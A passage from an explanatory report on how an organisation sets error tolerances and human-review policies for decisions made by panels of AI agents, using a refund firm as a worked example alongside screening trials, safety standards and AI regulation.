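People also tend to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. Stephen Mitroff studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A refund reviewer who corrects misread dates every day could still miss a rare forged receipt.

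Some of these misses may happen because reviewers enter the wrong answer by accident. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that people who rarely see a target can get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. If so, letting reviewers change their last answer would catch some of the missed errors with little extra work.

All these experiments used images, so their exact miss rates may not apply to people reading refund claims. But the firm's queues also differ in how common errors are. The agents' decision is wrong on 20% of split claims and 2% of unanimous claims. Adding the unanimous claims to the reviewers' queue would lower the share of wrong decisions in it from 20% to 7.4%, and reviewers might then miss more of the errors they now catch.

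### What a lower catch rate does to the refund firm

If the firm's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the break-even error rate would rise from 3.1% to 18.4% (5 / (0.136 × 200)). Only the three-to-two claims, which are wrong 30% of the time, would be worth reviewing. A $5 review of a four-to-one claim would prevent an expected loss of $2.72.

Even the best of the four review policies, reviewing the three-to-two claims, would then save little. It would cost the firm $143,260 a month, including the cost of the remaining errors, compared with $148,000 for reviewing nothing. If the firm relied on the 80% figure and reviewed every split claim, it would expect 260 wrong decisions a month to take effect, but the actual number would be 658.

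A firm worried about missed errors might respond by reviewing everything. If that lowered the catch rate from 80% to 60%, because reviewers were tired or errors were rarer, the extra 7,000 reviews would reduce the number of errors caught:

| Claims that people review | Catch rate | Errors caught | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 split claims | 80% | 480 | $15,000 |
| All 10,000 claims | 80% | 592 | $50,000 |
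| All 10,000 claims | 60% | 444 | $50,000 |

If the catch rate drops below 65% when reviewers see every claim, they catch fewer errors than they would by reviewing only the claims on which the agents split. They would also overturn more correct decisions. At a false-overturn rate of 1%, they would wrongly overturn 93 if they saw every claim and 24 if they saw only the splits.

When reviewers catch few errors, reviewing the same claim twice can also be worthwhile. With 3,000 reviews, the firm can check every split claim once or every three-to-two claim twice. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, single reviews correct 480 errors and double reviews correct 432. If they catch 13.6%, single reviews correct 82 and double reviews correct 114. Double reviews correct more errors whenever the catch rate is below 67%, provided the second reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first's. If two reviewers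 tend to miss the same errors, the second review catches fewer errors.

### A trial that moved reviews to the riskiest cases

Breast-screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms needed the second reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

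In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read each scan without these marks and then switched them on.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results after two years of follow-up, including interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

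| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

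Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings than those in the control group and found 29% more cancers. They found one cancer per 181 readings, compared with one per 419 in the control group. The share of cancers caught rose by almost seven percentage points, with practically no increase in false alarms.

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result rules out a larger one.

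Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped those women, or it may have led to treatment for some cancers that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

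Most of the cancers that radiologists found were in the scans that the AI score selected for a second reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, which made up only 7.2% of the total but contained 208 of the 244 cancers found (85%). About one in 14 of these scans showed cancer, compared with one in 5,000 of those that scored 1 to 7. The 85% may be slightly too high, because the second reading gave radiologists a better chance of finding any cancer in the top-scoring scans.

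Lång and colleagues also tried to use the low-prevalence effect by showing radiologists each scan's score. They expected radiologists to search harder when they knew cancer was common among scans with that score, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare.

The radiologists didn't simply defer to the AI. They were told to call back every woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women. The AI group's lead in cancers found grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, which Hernström and colleagues suggest may reflect radiologists learning to work with the system. Lång and colleagues warn that the opposite could happen over the years if good results lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much.

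The trial cannot show how much of its result came from moving the second readings and how much from the AI's marks and scores. Every scan still had at least one reading by a radiologist, so the trial supports moving second reviews to the riskiest cases but doesn't show that an organisation can safely drop the first review of the others. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

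### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An organisation can measure its catch rate by mixing decisions known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they correct. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends doing it regularly, with invented failures or replays of real ones. For a past case, people first establish the right answer, taking as much time as they need. The organisation then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their usual workload.

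The refund firm could plant 100 wrong decisions a month among its 3,000 split claims, at a cost of $500 in extra reviews. Its software would have to stop every planted decision from reaching a customer, even if reviewers missed it. If reviewers corrected 80 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%, so between 218 and 314 wrong decisions a month would take effect. That range is precise enough to settle the review policy, because reviewing every split claim is worth the cost if the catch rate is above 25%. The firm could measure the false-overturn rate in the same way, by planting decisions it knows to be right.

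Airports already use planted errors. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require this system, and that airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that did not.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Participants looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, participants found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.7%. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the added displays. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose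 from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

The planted targets apparently worked by making that kind of target seem more common. A firm that plants only misread dates may therefore make its reviewers better at finding misread dates but not forged receipts. The measured catch rate would also apply only to errors like the planted ones, so the firm should plant the kinds of error that would hurt it most and make them as hard to spot as real ones.

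Planted errors don't always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases caught no more cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also increased false alarms. At a refund firm, more false alarms would mean that reviewers overturn more correct decisions.

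### Limiting the load and showing the disagreement

The Gradient Institute's report recommends setting a separate limit on reviewers' workload for each level of risk. To check whether reviewers are coping, it suggests tracking how long cases wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each decision takes, how often reviewers override the agents and what share of planted errors they catch. The share of planted errors caught is the most informative measure, because a reviewer who works fast may be either skilled or careless.

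There is no general figure for how many reviews a person can do before their accuracy falls. People in Anthropic's experiment did much worse after 50 requests, but reviewing a request can take seconds, while reviewing a refund claim can take ten minutes. The refund firm could plant errors at different points in a shift and limit the number of reviews per shift to just below the point where the catch rate starts to fall. If the catch rate falls because errors are rare, shorter shifts may not help, and the firm would do better to remove low-risk claims from the queue.

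Making people work more slowly is unlikely to be enough. Wolfe and colleagues found that forcing slower responses did not help people find rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe an attempt to use an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. These people searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets.

Making errors easier to find is more promising. In Lijo's model of checking, a person stops once further checking would take more time than it saves. The share of drafts that go out with an error then depends on how long errors take to find, not on how often the AI makes them, unless the AI is so accurate that checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix once found, and ten hours to put right if missed. About 0.85% of drafts then go out with an error, whether the AI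 errs on 2% of them or 30%. Halving the time it takes to find an error would halve that share, while a more accurate AI would mainly save the checker time.

Showing reviewers where the agents disagreed can help them find errors faster. If four agents approve a refund and the fifth objects that the return date falls outside the policy, the reviewer knows to check the date first. The Gradient Institute's report recommends a readable summary of the task, the agents involved and the relevant context whenever one agent passes work to another. The firm could add the votes and the dissenting agent's reason to that summary.

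The order in which reviewers see this information may matter. MASAI's radiologists knew the risk score from the start but saw the AI's marks only after their own first reading. The firm could tell reviewers at the start that the agents split three to two on a claim, which warns them that errors are common among such claims. It could then show the agents' reasons after the reviewer has formed a view. When people audit unanimous claims, the firm should probably hide the vote, since knowing that all five agents agreed encourages quick approval. MASAI tested a single AI score, and reviewers may respond differently to a split vote, so the firm should use planted errors to compare catch rates when reviewers see the split and when they don't.

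## Fixing the error rate the organisation will accept

The refund firm can work out the cheapest policy from its costs and catch rates, but it still has to decide how many wrong decisions it will accept. The cheapest policy may leave customers with more errors than the board would defend in public, or rely on agents where the law requires a person.

### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

Risk managers use the terms *risk appetite* and *risk tolerance* for what an organisation will accept, but the main frameworks define them differently. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, leaves most of its definitions to a separate vocabulary (TechTarget, *ISO 31000 vs COSO*), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022). That vocabulary defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue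 or keep, and risk tolerance as its readiness to bear *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the organisation has taken measures against it.

COSO, a group of American accounting and finance associations, publishes a rival framework. PECB's *Balancing Risk Appetite and Strategy Execution* (2025) quotes COSO's definition of appetite, which is close to ISO's. COSO defines tolerance differently, as "the acceptable level of variation in performance relative to achievement of objectives". It adds that in financial reporting, organisations typically express tolerance as materiality, roughly the size of mistake that would matter to a reader of the accounts.

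The refund firm could use either definition. In ISO's terms, it would ask whether it is ready to bear the 260 wrong decisions that take effect each month after people have reviewed every split claim. In COSO's terms, it might aim for an error rate of 0.5% and tolerate up to 1%. Here, "error tolerance" means the upper end of such a range.

The US standards agency NIST uses ISO's definition of risk tolerance in its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Organisations should follow any limits their sector or the law has set, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none.

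ISO 31000 also separates measuring a risk from judging it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) stress in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the judgment depends on the organisation's risk appetite and the particular use. A data team can find that 2% of unanimous decisions are wrong, but it has no authority to decide that customers should accept that error rate.

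### From a board's statement to a number

Suppose the refund firm's board writes, "We accept occasional mistakes so that customers get quick answers, but they should rarely have to fight for money we owe them." This statement of risk appetite is too vague to program as an acceptance rule. The firm first has to choose which decisions the statement covers, which harm to count and how much of that harm to tolerate. It applies the statement to all 10,000 monthly refund claims. It measures harm by the number of complaints it upholds, because each one comes from a customer who had to fight for a refund. The board decides to tolerate five upheld complaints a month.

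Safety engineers derive a limit on errors from a limit on harm. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, bases the required reliability of a safeguard on how bad the accident would be and how often the safeguard has to act. For example, a tank might have a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. A rupture could kill someone, so the operator accepts at most one in 20,000 years. If the pressure gets too high about once every ten years, the valve must act about 2,000 times in that period and may fail only once, so its chance of failing each time can be at most about 1 in 2,000.

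The standard sorts these requirements into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Acceptable chance of failure each time |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The valve needs SIL 3. If a rupture would damage only equipment, the operator might accept one every 500 years, and a valve that fails once in every 50 times it is needed (SIL 1) would be enough. If a rupture could kill someone and the pressure got too high every year, the valve could fail at most once in 20,000 times, which requires SIL 4. For safeguards that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

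The refund firm can do the same calculation. Suppose that one in 20 of the wrong decisions that take effect leads to a complaint the firm upholds. (Customers who wrongly receive a refund don't complain, and many who wrongly don't receive one give up.) Then

error tolerance = acceptable harms a month / (decisions a month × chance that an error causes the harm)

= 5 / (10,000 × 0.05) = 1%.

The firm can therefore let at most 100 wrong decisions take effect each month, counting both those accepted without review and those that reviewers got wrong.

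This tolerance depends on volume. If the firm grows to 20,000 claims a month and the board still accepts only five upheld complaints, the tolerance falls to 0.5%. A firm that keeps the same percentage as it grows accepts more harm, perhaps without noticing. The severity of the harm matters just as much. If 100 of the monthly claims are very large and the board will accept only one wrong decision on them a year, the tolerance for those claims is 1 in 1,200, or about 0.08%.

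The firm should not describe its agents as meeting a safety integrity level, even if their error rate falls within one of the bands. IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, such as a part wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a design fault that causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers calculate a rate for random failures, but they control systematic ones mainly through prescribed design and testing methods. Shared errors among AI agents are closer to design faults. If all five agents misread a new returns policy, they may make a month's worth of errors in a day.

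The one-in-20 figure is also an estimate, and the firm could lower it by making it harder to complain. Fewer errors would then lead to complaints, so the formula would allow a higher error rate, even though just as many customers would be losing money.

### When the tolerance rules out the cheapest policy

The firm cannot meet a 1% error tolerance if it accepts unanimous decisions without review, however well people review the rest. The unanimous decisions alone contain 140 errors a month, and the limit is 100. Accepting them is still the cheapest option, because reviewing them costs more than it saves.

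Reviewing every claim once is still not enough. At an 80% catch rate, 148 of the 740 errors survive, or 1.5% of all claims. Having a second person check the three-to-two splits, where errors are most common, brings the total below 100 if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated:

| What people review | Errors that take effect | Share of all claims | Monthly cost, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
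| Every split once | 260 | 2.6% | $67,000 |
| Every split once, three-to-two splits twice | 188 | 1.9% | $60,100 |
| Every claim once | 148 | 1.5% | $79,600 |
| Every claim once, three-to-two splits twice | 76 | 0.8% | $72,700 |

The second check saves more than it costs, since 6% of claims with a three-to-two vote are still wrong after one review, above the break-even point of 3.1%. Only the policy in the last row meets the tolerance, and it requires human review of every decision.

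Even that policy has little margin. The second reviewer has to catch at least 54% of the errors the first one missed. Reviewers must also leave nearly all correct decisions alone, because even a 1% false-overturn rate would put the firm well over its limit again.

To do better, the firm can improve its reviewers, improve its agents or narrow the task. With one review of every claim, reviewers would have to catch 86.5% of errors instead of 80%. To keep accepting unanimous decisions, the firm needs better agents. The split claims would still contribute 48 errors after the double checks, so the 7,000 unanimous claims could contain at most 52. Their error rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.7%.

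Narrowing the task means removing the claims that the agents handle badly. In the earlier example, 60 of the 140 errors among unanimous claims were in the 500 claims for gifts bought abroad. If a specialist team decided those 500 claims without mistakes, 80 errors would remain among the other unanimous claims and 48 among the splits. The total of 128 is still 28 too many, so the firm would have to find another weak group.

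The board could also change the 1% limit, and it should know what keeping it costs. The policy in the last row costs $12,600 a month more than the cheapest one and prevents 112 errors. At one upheld complaint for every 20 errors, that is $2,250 for each complaint avoided, on top of the $200 that the firm already counts for every error. The board may decide to pay this, or to accept nine upheld complaints a month instead of five. Either would be better than keeping 1% in the policy document while running a system that produces 2.6%.

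### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even after they have met their own limit. Safety engineers call the result *ALARP*, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

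Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combined this test with fixed limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE treats a job that kills more than one worker in 1,000 a year as unacceptable in nearly all circumstances, and a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, employers have to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

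No statute defines "grossly". At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested that a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit when workers were at risk. For the public, it suggested a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones.

These factors would change the refund firm's decision about unanimous claims. Reviewing such a claim costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $3.20, so the cost is 1.6 times the benefit. The firm would skip the review under the ordinary break-even rule, but would have to carry it out with a factor of two. In general, if g is the factor, the firm should review a claim when its chance of error is above c / (g × d × L). With g = 2, the threshold falls from 3.1% to 1.6%.

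The firm can also use ALARP to judge when it has done enough. If better agents cut the error rate on unanimous claims to 0.5%, a $5 review would prevent 80 cents of loss on average. The review would cost over six times its benefit, so the firm could reasonably skip it.

This test comes from the law on death and injury, and a firm that would repay its customers has less reason to spend $5 to save $3.20. The case for a factor above one is stronger when the harm falls on someone else and money cannot fully repair it, as when a benefits office wrongly stops a family's income. Another weakness of ALARP as a rule for managers is that whoever picks the factor largely determines the answer.

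### A different rule for each tier

A single tolerance for all refund claims treats a $20 refund like a $5,000 one. Many organisations instead sort decisions into tiers by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily they could undo it. The refund firm's tiers might be:

| Decision | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|
| Approve a refund of up to $100 | At least four of five agents agree |
| Approve a refund of $100 to $1,000, or refuse one of up to $1,000 | All five agree |
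| Approve or refuse a refund above $1,000 | A person decides, with the votes as advice |
| Close a customer's account for fraud | Two people decide, and the agents have no access to the function |

Each tier needs its own tolerance and its own measured error rate. Under the four-of-five rule, 3.4% of decisions across all claims are wrong, but the error rate for small approvals could be much higher or lower.

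A mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it. The firm can reverse a wrongful refusal in a minute if the customer appeals, but many customers never will. A wrongly paid refund may be easy to find in the accounts but impossible to recover. The table therefore requires agreement from four agents to approve a small refund and from five to refuse one.

Agents should not be allowed to take some actions, however many of them agree. Five matching votes give little protection when the agents make the same errors, and the tolerable error rate for a disastrous action may be far lower than any rate the firm could show its agents achieve. The 0.08% tolerance for very large claims is already that low.

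The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar approach to tiers in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying an AI system by the possible consequences, the authority the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, not by how sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The factors that a bank may weigh also include reversibility and the effect on customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's term, taken from a recent executive order, for what the law had called artificial intelligence.)

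Advertising has some of the most detailed public examples of tiers and caps, because AI agents now buy ads with their clients' money. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Ad Context Protocol, an open standard for such purchases. In an example from the protocol's documentation, an agent running a campaign with a $50,000 budget may, without asking, spend up to $20,000 in one transaction and move up to $5,000 between sellers. When it proposes a $25,000 television purchase, a separate governance agent holds the request until a person approves it. Sellers also run their own check, so the buying agent cannot skip this step.

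The protocol also requires human review of campaigns involving housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals, whatever the spending limit, and advertisers cannot switch it off. A buying agent from the industry body IAB Tech Lab holds every booking for approval by default, and it can propose moving at most 30% of a budget at once. Fluency, a company that says it manages $3 billion a year in advertising, does not let language models spend money. Ordinary software does the spending under rules that the advertiser has set.

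All these limits restrict what an agent may do, however confident it is and however many agents agree, so they still work when every agent makes the same mistake. But a cap on single transactions does not limit total losses. If 500 forged claims for $90 each pass under the refund firm's $100 limit, the firm loses $45,000. It also needs a cap on the total that agents can pay out in a day, and a check for large claims split into small ones. The payment system should enforce both caps, so that no instruction to the agents can change them.

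Rijo adds that a threshold needs a named person to receive the request and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Limits also go out of date. In 1994, the US government let officials make purchases of up to $2,500 without competing quotes, and after adjustments for inflation the limit is now $15,000. An organisation can test a new limit before enforcing it by only recording what it would have blocked, a mode the Ad Context Protocol supports. The refund firm could use such a test to find out how many claims each tier would send to people.

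### The trouble with risk matrices

Organisations often assign decisions to tiers with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The refund firm might use this one:

| Chance of error | Cost of $10 to $100 | Cost of $100 to $1,000 | Cost of $1,000 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | Medium | High | High |
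| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| 0.1% to 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A group of claims with an 11% chance of an error that costs $110 has an expected loss of $12.10 a claim, and the matrix rates it high. Another group, with a 9% chance of an error that costs $900, has an expected loss of $81 a claim, nearly seven times as much, but the matrix rates it only medium.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and clearly rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It gives many very different risks the same rating and rates some smaller risks higher than larger ones. People also have to decide what counts as "severe" or "likely", so two careful people can place the same risk in different cells.

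Matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1. A risk is rated low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above it. If the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every risk, a risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and a low rating, while one with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.065 and a medium rating. Every medium risk here has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random. Refund claims could easily follow this pattern, with errors frequent on small claims and rare on large ones.

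Defenders reply that many of these faults come from poor design. In 2012 E. S. Levine recommended logarithmic scales, on which each band covers values a fixed number of times larger than the band before. The refund firm's matrix already uses them. It can still rate one risk medium and a smaller one high, but the error is never more than tenfold, and it never rates one risk low and a smaller one high. In 2015 Nijs Jan Duijm suggested plotting risks on continuous scales, which removes the jumps between cells. Matrices also help people discuss risks for which they have no data, and Cox himself advised using them with caution and explaining the judgments built into them.

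The refund firm can reasonably use a matrix on the first day, when it has to sort new kinds of claims into tiers before measuring anything. Once it has error rates and costs, it can multiply them and no longer needs the matrix. Severity still deserves separate attention, because a board may refuse to risk one $100,000 error even if it would accept 1,000 errors of $100, which cost the same in total.

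### Who should own the number

The people who build the agents have an incentive to choose a loose tolerance because it raises the automation rate. Reviewers may prefer a strict one to protect their jobs, or a loose one to shorten their queue. ISO defines the *risk owner* as the person with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. At the refund firm, that should be the executive who answers for refunds, including complaints about them. NIST says those who govern the organisation can set its overall risk tolerance, and it leaves management to align the technical work with it.

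Banks have the longest experience of dividing up this work. From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on the risks of relying on statistical models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is explicitly not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

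A footnote in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. In July 2026, the agencies were planning to ask the public for information on both kinds of AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

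The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with its framework for examiners, which is also not binding on banks. It suggests that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. Banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI under the framework, because AI contributes to risks they already manage, such as bad loans or failed payments. By the same reasoning, the refund firm's tolerance should cover all wrong refunds, whether staff or agents decide them. The firm should also know how many mistakes its staff made before it introduced the agents.

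State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Although the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 guidance excludes agents, two of its principles apply well to them. Banks should assess the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, which is the same problem as shared errors among agents. They should also subject models to *effective challenge*, which is criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. SR 26-2 warns of conflicts of interest between those who develop a model and those who validate it. Under the guidance, internal audit judges whether the whole process works.

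At the refund firm, the head of refunds could propose the 1% tolerance and the board could approve it. The team that runs the agents would then choose an acceptance rule to meet it. Someone outside that team would measure the error rate and have the power to suspend automatic decisions if it is too high. The firm should record the tolerance, its denominator, the reasoning behind it and the date of the next review.

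Changes to the acceptance rule need the same care, because a small edit to a settings file can lower the number of votes required from five to four. COSO's guidance on generative AI calls for documented approval of threshold changes, according to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*. The Ad Context Protocol's documentation describes the protocol's spending limit as "a human decision, not a technical default", and the agent cannot change it.

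### Where the law requires a person

For some decisions, the law limits automation however many agents agree. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not ordinary shop refunds. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most of these systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so a rule that accepts some decisions without individual approval can be lawful if the oversight is effective.

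Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

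Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let people have a person intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

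A decision that five agents agree on is still based solely on automated processing. Under European data protection authorities' guidance, adding a human reviewer changes that only if the review is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a firm whose reviewers approve nearly everything the agents recommend, so the catch rate may matter legally as well as financially. It is less clear whether refusing a small refund affects a customer seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The European Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025, so a firm that relies on one of its exceptions should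 check the current text.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do and to require human approval at important checkpoints. Its examples include high-stakes decisions and actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Read strictly, this would require a person to approve every refund. A firm following the guidance would have to decide whether a $20 payment is important enough to need approval, and record that decision in its tiers.

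## Testing a threshold on cases with known answers

Once the board has set a tolerance, the firm has to find out which acceptance rules meet it by estimating each rule's error rate on a sample of claims whose right answers it has established.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should resemble the claims the panel will decide after launch. The firm can draw it at random from recent claims, leaving out any it used to write the agents' instructions or choose between models, because the panel will probably do better on those than on new ones. The firm then runs the panel on the sample exactly as it will after launch, and experts decide the same claims without seeing the panel's votes. The firm can count the errors under each acceptance rule and look for the rule that accepts the most claims while keeping errors within the tolerance.

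Lonkar adds that an organisation should set its limits before anyone sees the results, and that related cases may not be independent. If 20 refund claims concern the same faulty batch of kettles, the firm may learn little more from them than from one claim.

### From the observed rate to an upper bound

Suppose the experts check 500 unanimous claims and find 10 wrong decisions. The observed error rate is 2%, but checking another 500 might easily turn up 6 wrong decisions or 15, so the firm needs to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

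If k of m labelled decisions are wrong, the exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate u for which

Σ C(m, i) u<sup>i</sup> (1 − u)<sup>m−i</sup> = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is u. For 10 errors in 500 cases, u is about 3.4%. If the true rate were higher, a sample with 10 or fewer errors would occur less than one time in 20.

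The firm should approve a rule only if this upper bound is within the tolerance. Ten errors in 500 cases would meet a 4% tolerance but not a 2.5% one. A 2.5% tolerance allows at most six errors in 500, and a panel whose true error rate is 2% would make that few only about one time in eight.

A sample with no errors still leaves some doubt. After 100 correct decisions in a row, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. For its very large claims, the firm tolerated one error in 1,200. To show that the agents met this limit, it would need about 3,600 correct decisions in a row, which would take three years at 100 such claims a month.

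If the firm relied on the observed rate instead, a rule whose true error rate was just above the tolerance would pass nearly half the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found a similar result with real models. Their models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and answered only when their confidence was above a threshold. The confidence score worked rather like a vote, averaging the probabilities a model gave to each answer over five prompts, each with different examples of human judgments. The researchers set the threshold on 500 labelled cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data.

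| Test and target | Method for setting the threshold | Runs that met the target | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | Observed rate, GPT-4 | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | Binomial bound, three models | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people | Observed rate, GPT-4 | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people | Binomial bound, three models | 91.0% | 63.2% |

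Jung and colleagues set the bound at 90% confidence, so success in about 91% of runs matches the theory's prediction. The comparison is slightly uneven because the second method let two cheaper models answer the cases they were confident about and passed only the rest to GPT-4. Still, the method with the bound answered about as many cases.

### Trying several rules on the same cases

Suppose the firm will tolerate errors in 4% of accepted decisions, and its experts label 1,000 random claims. If the sample happens to match the true rates, the results are:

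| Acceptance rule | Labelled claims accepted | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| At least four agree | 850 | 29 | 3.4% | 4.6% |
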